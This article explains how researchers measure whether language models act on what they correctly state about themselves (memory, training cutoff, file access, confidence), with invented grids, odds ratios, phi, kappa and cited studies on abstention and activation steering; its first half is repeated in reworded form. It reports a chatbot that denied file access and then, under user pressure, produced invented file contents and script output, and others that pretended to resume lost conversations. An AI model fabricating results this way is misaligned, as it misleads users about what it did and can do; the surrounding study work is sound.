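# Item-level and model-level association between stated and enacted self-knowledge in language models

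## Stating a fact about oneself and acting on it

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word fragment at a time. Developers train it on a large body of writing, train it further to hold conversations, and deploy it in chat windows, coding tools and customer-service lines. Some of the facts a model can get right or wrong are about itself, such as when its training data end, whether it can open a web page, and whether it can still access yesterday's conversation. Users can ask about these facts, or they can give the model a task that goes wrong if its reply ignores them.

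A model that correctly answers a question about itself may still do poorly on a task that depends on the answer. Researchers can measure how often the two abilities go together, either within a single model or across a collection of models. The distinction also matters for safety testing, where *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on situational awareness (a model's ability to access and apply knowledge of itself and its circumstances) as "conflicted".

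### One fact, asked and used

A *self-fact* is a checkable fact about a model or its situation. For example, a model in a plain chat deployment keeps no memory of past conversations, because its only input is the text of the current conversation.

A *verbal item* asks the model to state a fact about itself. For example, the correct answer to "Do you remember our earlier conversations?" is no. A *matched task* requires the model to use the same fact without being asked about it. For example, a user writes, "Please repeat what you told me last week about my lease." A good reply explains that last week's conversation is not available, or asks the user to paste it in. The model fails the task if it makes up advice about the lease.

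*Stated self-knowledge* is what a model correctly says about itself when asked. *Enacted self-knowledge* is the knowledge about itself that a model's behavior shows it is using. The second definition deliberately excludes motive and mechanism. If a model invents advice it supposedly gave a user last week, that counts as a failure whether the model lacked the relevant fact about itself or knew it and went along with the user anyway.

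Both kinds of exchange occur in ordinary use. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 Python-related conversations from a free public chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot had no user accounts and no memory, but in eight conversations the user relied on an earlier one. One asked "do you remember our last convo?", which is effectively a verbal item, and the chatbot indicated that it could not. Another wanted to be reminded of an instruction they had given earlier, which is a matched task, and the chatbot passed by explaining that each interaction is "stateless". A third said that their laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics, and the chatbot failed by offering to pick the conversation up again. Because these were separate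 conversations, they don't show whether the two tests agree for any one model.

The same logs contain something closer to a matched pair, for a different fact about the chatbot. A user asked the chatbot to show the contents of a log file on their computer, and it replied that it had no access to any such file. The user kept asking, and the chatbot then produced file contents and the output of a script it had never run. It labeled the file an example, which makes this a milder failure than the invented lease advice would be, but the reply still disregarded what the chatbot had correctly said a few lines earlier.

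The correct answers on these tests depend on the deployment as well as the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same model may have a web search tool in one product and none in another. Memory also varies by deployment. Many assistants now store notes from earlier conversations, and for those the correct answer to the verbal item is yes. Testers can still build a matched task for these assistants by testing a slightly different fact, that the assistant has no record of a particular event. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes questions in which the user casually refers to things that never happened, and a good reply makes clear that the assistant has no such information.

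A model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, presents a different difficulty because the obvious way to find it is to ask the model, whose answer may be wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the cutoff each developer gives, the one the model states, and an estimate based on the model's knowledge. For Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, the developer gives August 2023, the model states 2021, and the estimate places breaks in the model's knowledge at April and August 2023. The model fails the verbal item because its answer is about two years too early. A natural matched task would be a request to update some code to the latest version of a library, where a good reply warns that newer versions may exist. O'Brien and colleagues found six conversations of roughly that sort, and the chatbot mentioned its cutoff in three of them.

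### A grid of models and facts

Suppose a tester has several models and a list of self-facts, with one verbal item and one matched task for each fact. The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each self-fact. Each cell holds a verbal result, V, and a behavioral result, B, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The grid below is invented and far too small for a real study.

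| | No memory of past chats | Training data end at a set date | Cannot open web pages | Cannot run code | Cannot see the user's files | Average V | Average B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 0 | V 0, B 0 | V 0, B 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model Q | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 0 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 0 | V 0, B 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Model R | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

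The *item-level* question compares cells within one row. Model P acts on two of the three facts it states correctly and on neither of the two it states wrongly, so for P a correct statement goes with correct action. Model Q acts on only two of the four facts it states correctly, and it also acts on the one it states wrongly, so its correct statements don't predict correct action. Model R states every fact correctly, so we cannot test whether it does worse on facts it misstates.

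The *model-level* comparison uses only the row averages in the last two columns. P scores lowest on both, Q is in the middle, and R scores highest. Across the three models, a higher verbal score goes with a higher behavioral score, even though the patterns within the rows look quite different. Results at the two levels can also contradict each other.

Model R's problem is common in practice. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, for each subject in a broad academic test. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, predicted 0% for every subject. Its measured rates varied, but identical predictions don't distinguish the riskier subjects, and they leave the association between predicted and measured rates undefined. To measure item-level association, testers therefore need facts that the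 model sometimes gets wrong and tasks that it sometimes fails.

An agreement score doesn't show whether statement and performance are linked either. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected a very similar grid for 18 models, with exam questions in place of self-facts. Each model answered hard questions and then said, yes or no, whether it thought it knew how to solve each one. Its score was the share of questions on which it was right and said yes, or was wrong and said no. But a model that got 90% of the questions right and always said yes would score 90%, even though its yes would carry no information about which questions it had failed. To test for a link, we have to compare accuracy on the questions where the model said yes with accuracy on those where it said no.

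### Correlation and confidence interval

When there are more than a few cells, researchers summarize the link in one number, a *correlation* (*r*), which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and below 0 high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other.

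A correlation measured on one limited sample would differ somewhat on another. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the measured value, computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. If the range includes zero, the data are consistent with no correlation.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as how cautious or long-winded they are, and repeated every item 30 times. He then collected the same models' replies to ordinary prompts and had people rate a sample of those replies for the same habits. The average correlation between self-description and rating, over five traits, was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The interval is consistent with a weak average correlation or none, but not with a moderate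 one.

For long-windedness alone, the correlation was 0.40, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.70, so the data are consistent with anything from a mild negative correlation to a strong positive one. Although the questionnaire produced about 258,000 answers, this calculation uses only 25 points because each model contributes one pair of averages.

### What each comparison is for

A company is about to launch an assistant without memory. During testing, someone asks it whether it remembers past conversations, and it correctly says no. Can the company expect it not to make something up when a user asks what it advised last week?

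Only the item-level association bears on that. The company needs to know whether this model does better on tasks matched to facts it states correctly than on tasks matched to facts it misstates. If it passes 80% of the matched tasks in both groups, a correct answer doesn't change the company's best estimate, which was already 80%. With a fact as simple as memory, the company could just run the matched task. The item-level association is most useful when the task is expensive or impossible to stage. Blandfort and Pawar give this as their reason for studying self-description, since long tasks with tools and several parties are costly to build and hard to measure faithfully.

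An item-level test can also mislead if the question and the task share a conversation, because the model's earlier answer is then part of its input. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared stated intentions with behavior in 11 models, both within one conversation and in separate ones. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's wrong answers, the correlation was clear within a shared conversation (*r* = 0.47) but collapsed when the questionnaire and the task ran separately. Separate conversations are closer to deployment, since users rarely quiz an assistant about itself before giving it work.

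The model-level association is useful to someone who wants to compare 25 models but lacks the resources to run behavioral tests on each. If verbal and behavioral scores line up across models, a short questionnaire can put the models in roughly the right order, whether or not any particular answer predicts any particular action. A good ranking therefore gives the company in the example no reason to trust the assistant's answer about memory. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the practical hope of replacing resource-intensive batteries of behavioral tests with lightweight probes, and model-level evidence would justify this when the aim is to choose between models.

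### Facts, tendencies and confidence

Few published studies cross-tabulate whether a model states a fact about itself and whether it acts on that fact. Researchers have paired several kinds of statement with several kinds of behavior, and a result for one pairing may not hold for another.

The closest parallel to the memory example is a study of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year models state when asked with the year their verb tense implies. To find the implied year, it gives models the opening "In 2019 there", with many different years in place of 2019, and identifies the year at which the next word changes from "was" to "is" or "will". When the prompt gave a different current year, the stated year changed to match in 94.6% of cases and the implied year in 1.7%. One can therefore correct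 what a model says about its situation and leave what it does almost unchanged. Verb tense is a limited example of behavior, though, because no task's success depends on it.

A second group of studies concerns *tendencies*. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict rates of their own behavior, Contreras used descriptions of habits, and Kocielnik and colleagues used stated intentions and personality traits. No developer's documentation establishes how often a model will cave to pushback in chemistry compared with law. That can only be measured, and a model cannot have learned the result from its training data the way it can learn the sentence "I have no memory of past conversations". This seems to me a reason to expect stated and enacted self-knowledge to diverge more easily for tendencies than for self-facts, but it is a guess about mechanism that no study here tests.

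## Stating a fact about oneself and acting on it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, train it further to hold conversations, and use it in chat windows, coding tools and customer-service lines. A model can be right or wrong about itself, including when its training data end, whether it can open a web page, and whether it still has access to any of yesterday's conversation. Users can ask about these facts, or they can give the model a task that goes wrong if the reply ignores them.

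A model that correctly states a fact about itself may still fail to act on it. Researchers can measure how often correct statements and correct actions go together, either within a single model or across several models. The distinction also matters for safety testing. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on situational awareness (a model's ability to access and apply knowledge of itself and its circumstances) "conflicted".

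### One fact, asked and used

A *self-fact* is a checkable fact about a model or its situation. For example, a model in a plain chat deployment keeps no memory of past conversations, because each new conversation starts only from the text inside it.

A *verbal item* is a question that asks the model to state a fact about itself. For example, a model with no memory of past conversations should answer no to "Do you remember our earlier conversations?" A *matched task* requires the model to use the same fact without being asked about it, as when a user writes "Please repeat what you told me last week about my lease." The model succeeds if it explains that last week's conversation is not available or asks the user to paste it in, and fails if it makes up advice about the lease.

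*Stated self-knowledge* is what a model gets right about itself when asked, and *enacted self-knowledge* is what its behavior shows it is using about itself. The second definition deliberately leaves out the cause of the behavior, so a reply that invents last week's advice counts as a failure whether the model lacked the relevant fact about itself or knew it and went along with the user anyway.

Both kinds of exchange occur in ordinary use. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 Python-related conversations from a free public chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot had no user accounts or memory, but they found eight conversations in which the user relied on an earlier one. One user asked "do you remember our last convo?", which is effectively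 a verbal item, and the reply indicated that it could not. Another asked the chatbot to repeat an earlier instruction, which is a matched task, and the chatbot passed by explaining that each interaction is "stateless". A third said that their laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics, and the chatbot failed by offering to pick the conversation up again. Because these were separate conversations, they don't show whether the two tests agree for any one model.

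The same logs contain a conversation that comes closer to pairing a statement with behavior on the same self-fact, in this case the chatbot's lack of access to a file. A user asked the chatbot to show the contents of a log file, and it replied that it had no access to any such file. When the user kept asking, it produced file contents and the output of a script it had never run. It labeled the file an example, so this is a milder failure than the invented lease advice would be. Still, the chatbot disregarded what it had correctly said earlier in the conversation.

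The answer key for these tests depends on the deployment as well as the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that whether an assistant can search the web is a property of the deployment, since the same model may have a search tool in one product and none in another. Memory also depends on the deployment. Some assistants store notes from earlier conversations, and for those the correct answer to the verbal item is yes. The tester can still build a matched task for them by changing the self-fact slightly, to "I have no record of *that*". *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes questions in which the user casually refers to things that never happened, and a good reply makes clear that the assistant has no such information.

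Training cutoffs, the dates at which models' training data end, show why the answer key has to come from outside the model. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the cutoff each developer gives, the one the model states, and an estimate based on the model's knowledge. For Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, the developer gives August 2023 and the model states 2021, while the estimate finds breaks in the model's knowledge at April and August 2023. The model therefore fails the verbal item by roughly two years. A natural matched task would be a request to update code to the latest version of a library, where a good reply warns that newer versions may exist. O'Brien and colleagues found six conversations roughly like this, and the chatbot mentioned its cutoff in three of them.

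### A grid of models and facts

Suppose a tester has several models and a list of self-facts, with one verbal item and one matched task for each fact. The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each self-fact. Each cell holds a verbal result, V, and a behavioral result, B, each scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. The grid below is invented and far too small for a real study.

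| | No memory of past chats | Training data end at a set date | Cannot open web pages | Cannot run code | Cannot see the user's files | Average V | Average B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 0 | V 0, B 0 | V 0, B 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model Q | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 0 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 0 | V 0, B 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Model R | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 1 | V 1, B 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

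Answering the *item-level* question requires comparing cells within one row. Model P acts on two of the three facts it states correctly and on neither of the two it states wrongly, so for P, correct statements go with correct action. Model Q acts on only two of the four facts it states correctly and also on the one it states wrongly, so its correct statements do not predict correct action. Model R answers every verbal item correctly, so a tester cannot check whether it does worse on facts it misstates.

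The *model-level* association depends only on the row averages in the last two columns. P scores lowest on both, Q is in the middle, and R scores highest. Across the three models, a better verbal score goes with a better behavioral score, even though the individual cells differ considerably between rows. Item-level and model-level results can also contradict each other.

Model R's problem also occurs in real models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, for each subject in a broad academic test. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. Its measured rates varied, but a constant prediction cannot identify the risky subjects, and the comparison has no defined result. Testers who want an item-level answer therefore need facts that the model sometimes gets wrong and tasks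 that it sometimes fails.

The columns can also differ for reasons largely unrelated to self-knowledge. In the chatbot logs, O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit refusal in 62.9% of the conversations where a user wanted an image or other non-text output, but in only 25.3% of those where the user expected it to read a web page. They suggest that this may be because a text-only chatbot cannot fake a picture but can easily fake the summary of a page, which would make a matched task about web pages easier to fail.

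An agreement score is not enough to settle the item-level question either. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected a very similar grid for 18 models, using exam questions instead of self-facts. Each model answered a hard question, then answered yes or no when asked whether it knew how to solve it. Its score was the share of questions where it was right and answered yes, or was wrong and answered no. But a model that gets 90% of the questions right and always answers yes would score 90%, even though its yes gives no information about which questions it got wrong. The test of a link is whether a model performs better on the questions where it answers yes than on those where it answers no.

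### Correlation and confidence interval

With more than a few cells, researchers summarize the link in one number, the *correlation* (*r*), which ranges from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At +1 the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and below 0 high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other.

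Any measured correlation comes from a limited sample, so a new sample would give a somewhat different number. A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. If the range includes zero, the data do not rule out a true correlation of zero.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as how cautious or long-winded they are, and repeated every item 30 times. The same models then answered ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same habits. Over five traits, the average correlation between self-description and rating was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This interval is consistent with a weak average link or none, but not with a moderate one.

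For long-windedness alone, the correlation was 0.40, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.70, so the data are consistent with anything from a mild inverse link to a strong positive one. Although the questionnaire produced about 258,000 answers, this calculation rests on 25 points, because each model contributes one pair of averages.

### What each comparison is for

Suppose a company is about to launch an assistant that has no memory of past conversations. A tester asks whether it remembers them, and it correctly says no. Can the company now expect it not to make up advice it supposedly gave a user last week?

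Only the item-level association bears on that, because the company needs to know whether this model does better on matched tasks for the facts it states correctly than for those it misstates. If it passes 80% of the tasks in both groups, the company would do just as well to predict 80% without asking the model. For a fact as simple as memory, the company could just run the matched task. The item-level association is more useful when the task is hard or impossible to stage. Blandfort and Pawar give a similar reason for studying self-description, since long tasks with tools and several parties are hard to build and to measure faithfully.

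An item-level test can mislead if it asks the model about itself and gives it the task in the same conversation, because the model's earlier answer is then part of its input. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared stated intentions with behavior in 11 models, first within one conversation and then in separate ones. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others say even when it is wrong, the correlation was clear within a shared conversation (*r* = 0.47) but collapsed when the questionnaire and the task ran separately. Separate conversations are closer to deployment, since users rarely question an assistant about itself just before giving it work.

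The model-level association is instead useful to someone who wants to compare 25 models but can't afford to run behavioral tests on all of them. If verbal and behavioral scores line up across models, a cheap questionnaire can put the models in roughly the right order, even if individual answers don't predict individual actions. For the same reason, a good ranking gives the company in the example no reason to trust the assistant's answer about memory.

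### Facts, tendencies and confidence

Researchers have paired several kinds of statement with several kinds of behavior, and much of the published evidence does not concern facts about the model itself. A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of statement and behavior it relates.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the memory example. The researchers asked models what year it was and separately gave them openings such as "In 2019 there", varying the year, to see which verb tense came next. The year at which "was" gives way to "is" or "will" is the year the model's language implies. When the prompt named a different year, the stated year changed to it with 94.6% success and the implied year with 1.7%. So a developer can correct what a model states about its situation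 while barely changing the verb tenses it uses. Verb tense is a minor kind of behavior, though, and no user's task depends on it.

Other studies concern *tendencies*. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict rates of their own behavior, Contreras collected descriptions of habits, and Kocielnik and colleagues used stated intentions and personality traits. Developers' documentation doesn't establish how often a model will give in to pushback in chemistry compared with law, so this has to be measured. But a model can learn a sentence such as "I have no memory of past conversations" verbatim from its training data. Tendencies may therefore be harder to state correctly than self-facts, which is one reason not to treat a poor result on tendencies as a poor result on facts.

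*Confidence* differs because the fact being reported changes with every question. In the experiment behind *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model answers a question, reports how sure it is, and later chooses between passing the answer on to a user and admitting that it doesn't know. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) adds a penalty for wrong answers, ranging from 0.1 to 100. A heavy penalty should make a model hold back unless it is nearly certain, but neither the stated confidence nor the choice to answer changed significantly over that range. Both experiments test whether a model acts on its own estimate of whether its answer is right, and a model could do that well and still make up a conversation from last week.

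## Whether a model uses the particular facts it states

The invented grid had five facts per model, which is too few to show whether a model is more likely to use the facts it states correctly. Suppose a tester instead has 40 self-facts for a single model, each with a verbal item and a matched task. Every fact falls into one of four groups: the model states it correctly and uses it, states it correctly but doesn't use it, states it wrongly but uses it anyway, or does neither. The four counts form a *two-by-two table*, which the usual item-level measures summarize in different ways.

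### The two-by-two table

Models S and T are invented, and both face the same 40 facts.

| Model S | Used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated correctly | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Stated wrongly | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

| Model T | Used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated correctly | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| Stated wrongly | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Each model states 30 facts correctly and uses 20. In a model-level comparison, S and T would look the same, because both would have a verbal score of 75% and a behavioral score of 50%.

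S and T differ in their rate of use within each row. S uses 15 of the 30 facts it states correctly (50%) and 5 of the 10 it misstates (also 50%), so a correct answer from S doesn't change the tester's forecast for the matched task. T uses 19 of the 30 facts it states correctly (63%) but only 1 of the 10 it misstates (10%). A wrong answer from T is therefore strong evidence that it won't use the fact, but a correct answer is only weak evidence that it will, because T doesn't use more than a third of the facts it states correctly.

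### Odds ratio and phi

The gap between the two rates (0 points for S, 53 for T) is the simplest summary and probably the most useful for a company deciding whether to trust an answer. Researchers also report the odds ratio and the phi coefficient. Let *a* be the number of facts the model both states and uses, *b* the number it only states, *c* the number it only uses, and *d* the number it neither states nor uses.

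The *odds* of use in a row are the number of facts used divided by the number not used. The *odds ratio* compares the odds in the two rows:

odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

For S, the odds ratio is (15 × 5) ÷ (15 × 5) = 1, which means no link. For T, it is (19 × 9) ÷ (11 × 1), or about 15.5. An odds ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on how many facts of each kind the tester included. If the tester doubled the number of facts T states correctly, and T still used 63% of them, the ratio would stay the same.

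However, a single fact can change the odds ratio a lot. T used only one fact that it had misstated. If it had used two such facts and one fewer of the facts it stated correctly, the totals would be the same but the odds ratio would drop to 6. The usual 95% confidence interval for T's odds ratio runs from 1.7 to about 140. If *c* were 0, the ratio would be infinite, and analysts commonly add one half to every cell to avoid this.

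The *phi coefficient* (φ) is the correlation *r* from the previous section, applied to two columns of ones and zeros:

φ = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √[(a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d)]

For S, the numerator is 75 − 75, so φ = 0. For T, the numerator is 171 − 11 = 160 and the denominator is √(30 × 10 × 20 × 20), or about 346, so φ is about 0.46. T states 30 facts correctly but uses only 20, so at least ten correctly stated facts must go unused, and the highest φ possible with those totals is 0.58, not 1. T's 0.46 is therefore a stronger result than it looks, and φ is hard to compare between models with different totals.

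Forty facts are enough to detect a link as strong as T's. If the 20 facts T used had been chosen at random from the 40, they would have included at most one of the ten misstated facts only about 0.4% of the time. Weaker links are much harder to detect. Suppose a model used 17 of 30 correctly stated facts (57%) and 3 of 10 misstated ones (30%). A company would care about that gap, but phi would be 0.23, and choosing 20 facts at random would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 14% of the time.

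### Why raw agreement misleads

Counting how often the verbal item and the matched task give the same result is not a substitute for the analysis above. They match for S on 20 of 40 facts (15 both, 5 neither), or 50%, and for T on 28 of 40, or 70%.

The 50% sounds like a modest success and is actually nothing. S states 75% of the facts correctly and uses 50%. With no link at all, the two results would both be successes 37.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.50) and both failures 12.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.50), which adds up to exactly 50%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far the observed agreement gets from the chance level toward 100%:

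kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

S gets (0.50 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0, and T gets (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.40.

The correction matters most for models that do well. A model that states 95% of the facts correctly and uses 95% of them would reach about 90% agreement even with no link between stating a fact and using it, much as the imagined exam-taker in the previous section scored 90% by always answering yes. The model would rank above T on raw agreement.

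### What spoils the comparison

Phi and the odds ratio are undefined for a model like R in the previous section, which stated every fact correctly. If a model misstates two of the 40 facts, one side of the comparison has only two tasks. A tester can add harder facts until the model gets some wrong, but the result then applies to facts near the limit of what the model knows, which may not include the simple ones a company cares about.

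A model's behavior can also lack variation. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) had 20 models answer test questions and, after each one, choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Its main measure is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones, the same kind of gap as the 53 points for T. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini line, kept at least 95% of their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99%, even though its scored answers were all correct on four of the five groups of tasks. These models nearly always made the same choice, so a gap near zero doesn't establish that they lack information about their own errors.

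Guessing also weakens the link. Suppose a model knows 20 of the 40 facts, uses exactly those 20, and guesses at the rest. If the verbal items are open questions that it can't guess, phi is 1. If they are multiple choice with four options, it will guess about five of the other 20 correctly. These count as stated but not used, so phi drops to 0.77. With yes-or-no questions it will guess about ten correctly, and phi drops to 0.58. Facts about the model itself are easy to ask as yes-or-no questions, and when they concern its limits the correct answer is usually no, so a model that says no to everything would score well. Testers can mix in questions about things the model *can* do, or ask open questions such as "What happens to our conversation after I close this window?"

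A single sample per cell adds noise, since the same model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose a model states half the facts and uses exactly those. If each recorded result has a 10% chance of being wrong, phi will average about 0.64 instead of 1. Real noise can be worse. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), models changed their answer nearly 30% of the time when they saw a question again in a prompt with different surrounding material.

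Repeated sampling gives a more representative result than a single trial. The tester can ask each verbal item perhaps 20 times and run each matched task 20 times, then use the proportion of successes instead of a single one or zero, as Contreras did with the 30 repeats in his questionnaire. Setting the model to always pick its most likely next word makes the result repeatable but not representative, and a small change of wording can still flip it, so it's better to vary the wording between repeats as well.

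A model can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the self-fact. For example, a model that states its training cutoff correctly may botch a request for up-to-date code because it writes bad code. The tester can check for this by running the task again with the fact written into the prompt ("You have no information after August 2023"). If the model still fails, the original failure is weak evidence about whether it was using the fact. Conversely, a model that always asks for clarification would pass the lease task from the previous section without any knowledge of its own memory. To catch this, the tester can put last week's advice in the conversation and make the same request. A model that uses the fact should now repeat the advice. Even with both checks, a strong link between stating facts and using them may not be specific to the model under test, because some facts are easy or hard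 for every model.

### "I know the answer to this question"

Most of the item-level evidence is about whether a model knows the answer to a particular question. This kind of self-knowledge suits the method well because testers have an almost unlimited supply of questions and models get many of them wrong. The matched task is also easy to build, since it only has to let the model decline a question or pass it to someone else.

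For each question, the tester can record whether the model's answer is right, how sure the model says it is, and whether it commits to the answer. Comparing stated confidence with correctness measures whether the confidence is *accurate*, and comparing it with the decision to commit measures whether the model's behavior goes along with it, or loosely, whether the model *uses* it. A model might report 90% confidence on its wrong answers and 40% on its right ones, and decline exactly when it reports 40%. Its behavior would then follow its stated confidence perfectly, even though that confidence is inaccurate. Another model might report its chances accurately but answer every question.

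In the tables above, the top row held facts the model stated correctly. Confidence studies instead usually sort questions by whether the model said it was sure or unsure, regardless of whether that was justified. Their results bear on whether statement and action go together, but concluding that the model acts on knowledge requires separately checking that its statements are accurate.

A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), describes the findings on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, as "mixed and task-dependent". In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete tasks of 38 kinds and then rate their work from 1 to 10 on several scales. Confidence ratings were over-optimistic, and for most models another rating separated successes from failures better, usually how much effort the task had taken or how able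 the model was to do it. So a poor result for stated confidence partly reflects the tester's choice of question. The study doesn't test whether models act on any of these ratings.

### Stated confidence and declining to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested directly whether models use their confidence. They gave 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers, to GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Alibaba's Qwen 80B. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions, another case of too little variation.

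The models first answered each question, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match actual success rates on a separate set of 1,000 questions. Then, in a separate pass, they showed the model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", as its stated confidence.

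The researchers later asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them did. The researchers collected the confidence labels in a separate pass, so a model could not abstain merely because it had just read its own statement of doubt.

To test the link, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes/no outcome depends on several variables. They first predicted abstention from the rescaled probability, the question's difficulty, how easily a search could find relevant Wikipedia text, and features of the question's wording. They then added stated confidence to see whether the prediction improved. The last two columns below show pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 when the predictors do no better than the overall abstention rate and 1 when they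 predict every decision.

| Model | Questions declined | Stated confidence: separates right from wrong | Answer probability: separates right from wrong | Fit without stated confidence | Fit with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

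The middle columns give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. On this measure, stated confidence was barely informative about correctness. In its description of the rescaling step, the paper gives higher figures for answer probability (0.81 to 0.90), which would widen the gap with stated confidence.

Even so, stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models (*p* < 10⁻⁹ in each). The gains were moderate, between 0.035 and 0.064, and the full set of predictors still left most of the variation unexplained. For Gemma, stated confidence was a better single predictor of abstention than the model's own answer probability (0.175 against 0.143, with the same controls).

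The models clearly used their ratings, since they tended to decline the questions they rated as doubtful. But the ratings were poor guides to which answers were wrong. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The raw ratings missed actual success rates by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. A correction fitted on other questions reduced this to about 3 points or less, and the ratings were still linked to abstention afterwards. However, the correction can't make the ratings better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

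### What makes the evidence causal, and for what

A regression can show that two variables are associated after controlling for other measured variables. To show that confidence *drives* abstention, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the model itself. They could do this only with Gemma because the method needs access to a model's internal computations.

They picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In 25 of them, its best answer was far more probable than the abstain option, and in the other 25 the two were close in probability. They averaged Gemma's internal activity over each group and treated the difference between the averages as representing "more confident". They then added this difference to Gemma's internal activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked through 500 other questions, a technique called *activation steering*.

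Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. The questions and the prompt were the same throughout, so the pattern added by steering must have caused the difference.

It is less certain what the pattern represents. The researchers selected the 50 questions by how close the model came to abstaining, so the pattern may partly push the model toward or away from the abstain option itself, rather than change its general sense of confidence. They address this with an analysis that attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. However, Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained whenever the abstain option became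 more probable than the best answer. The shift in probability that is supposed to explain the decision is therefore nearly the same thing as the decision. A pattern taken from questions without an abstain option would have made a cleaner test.

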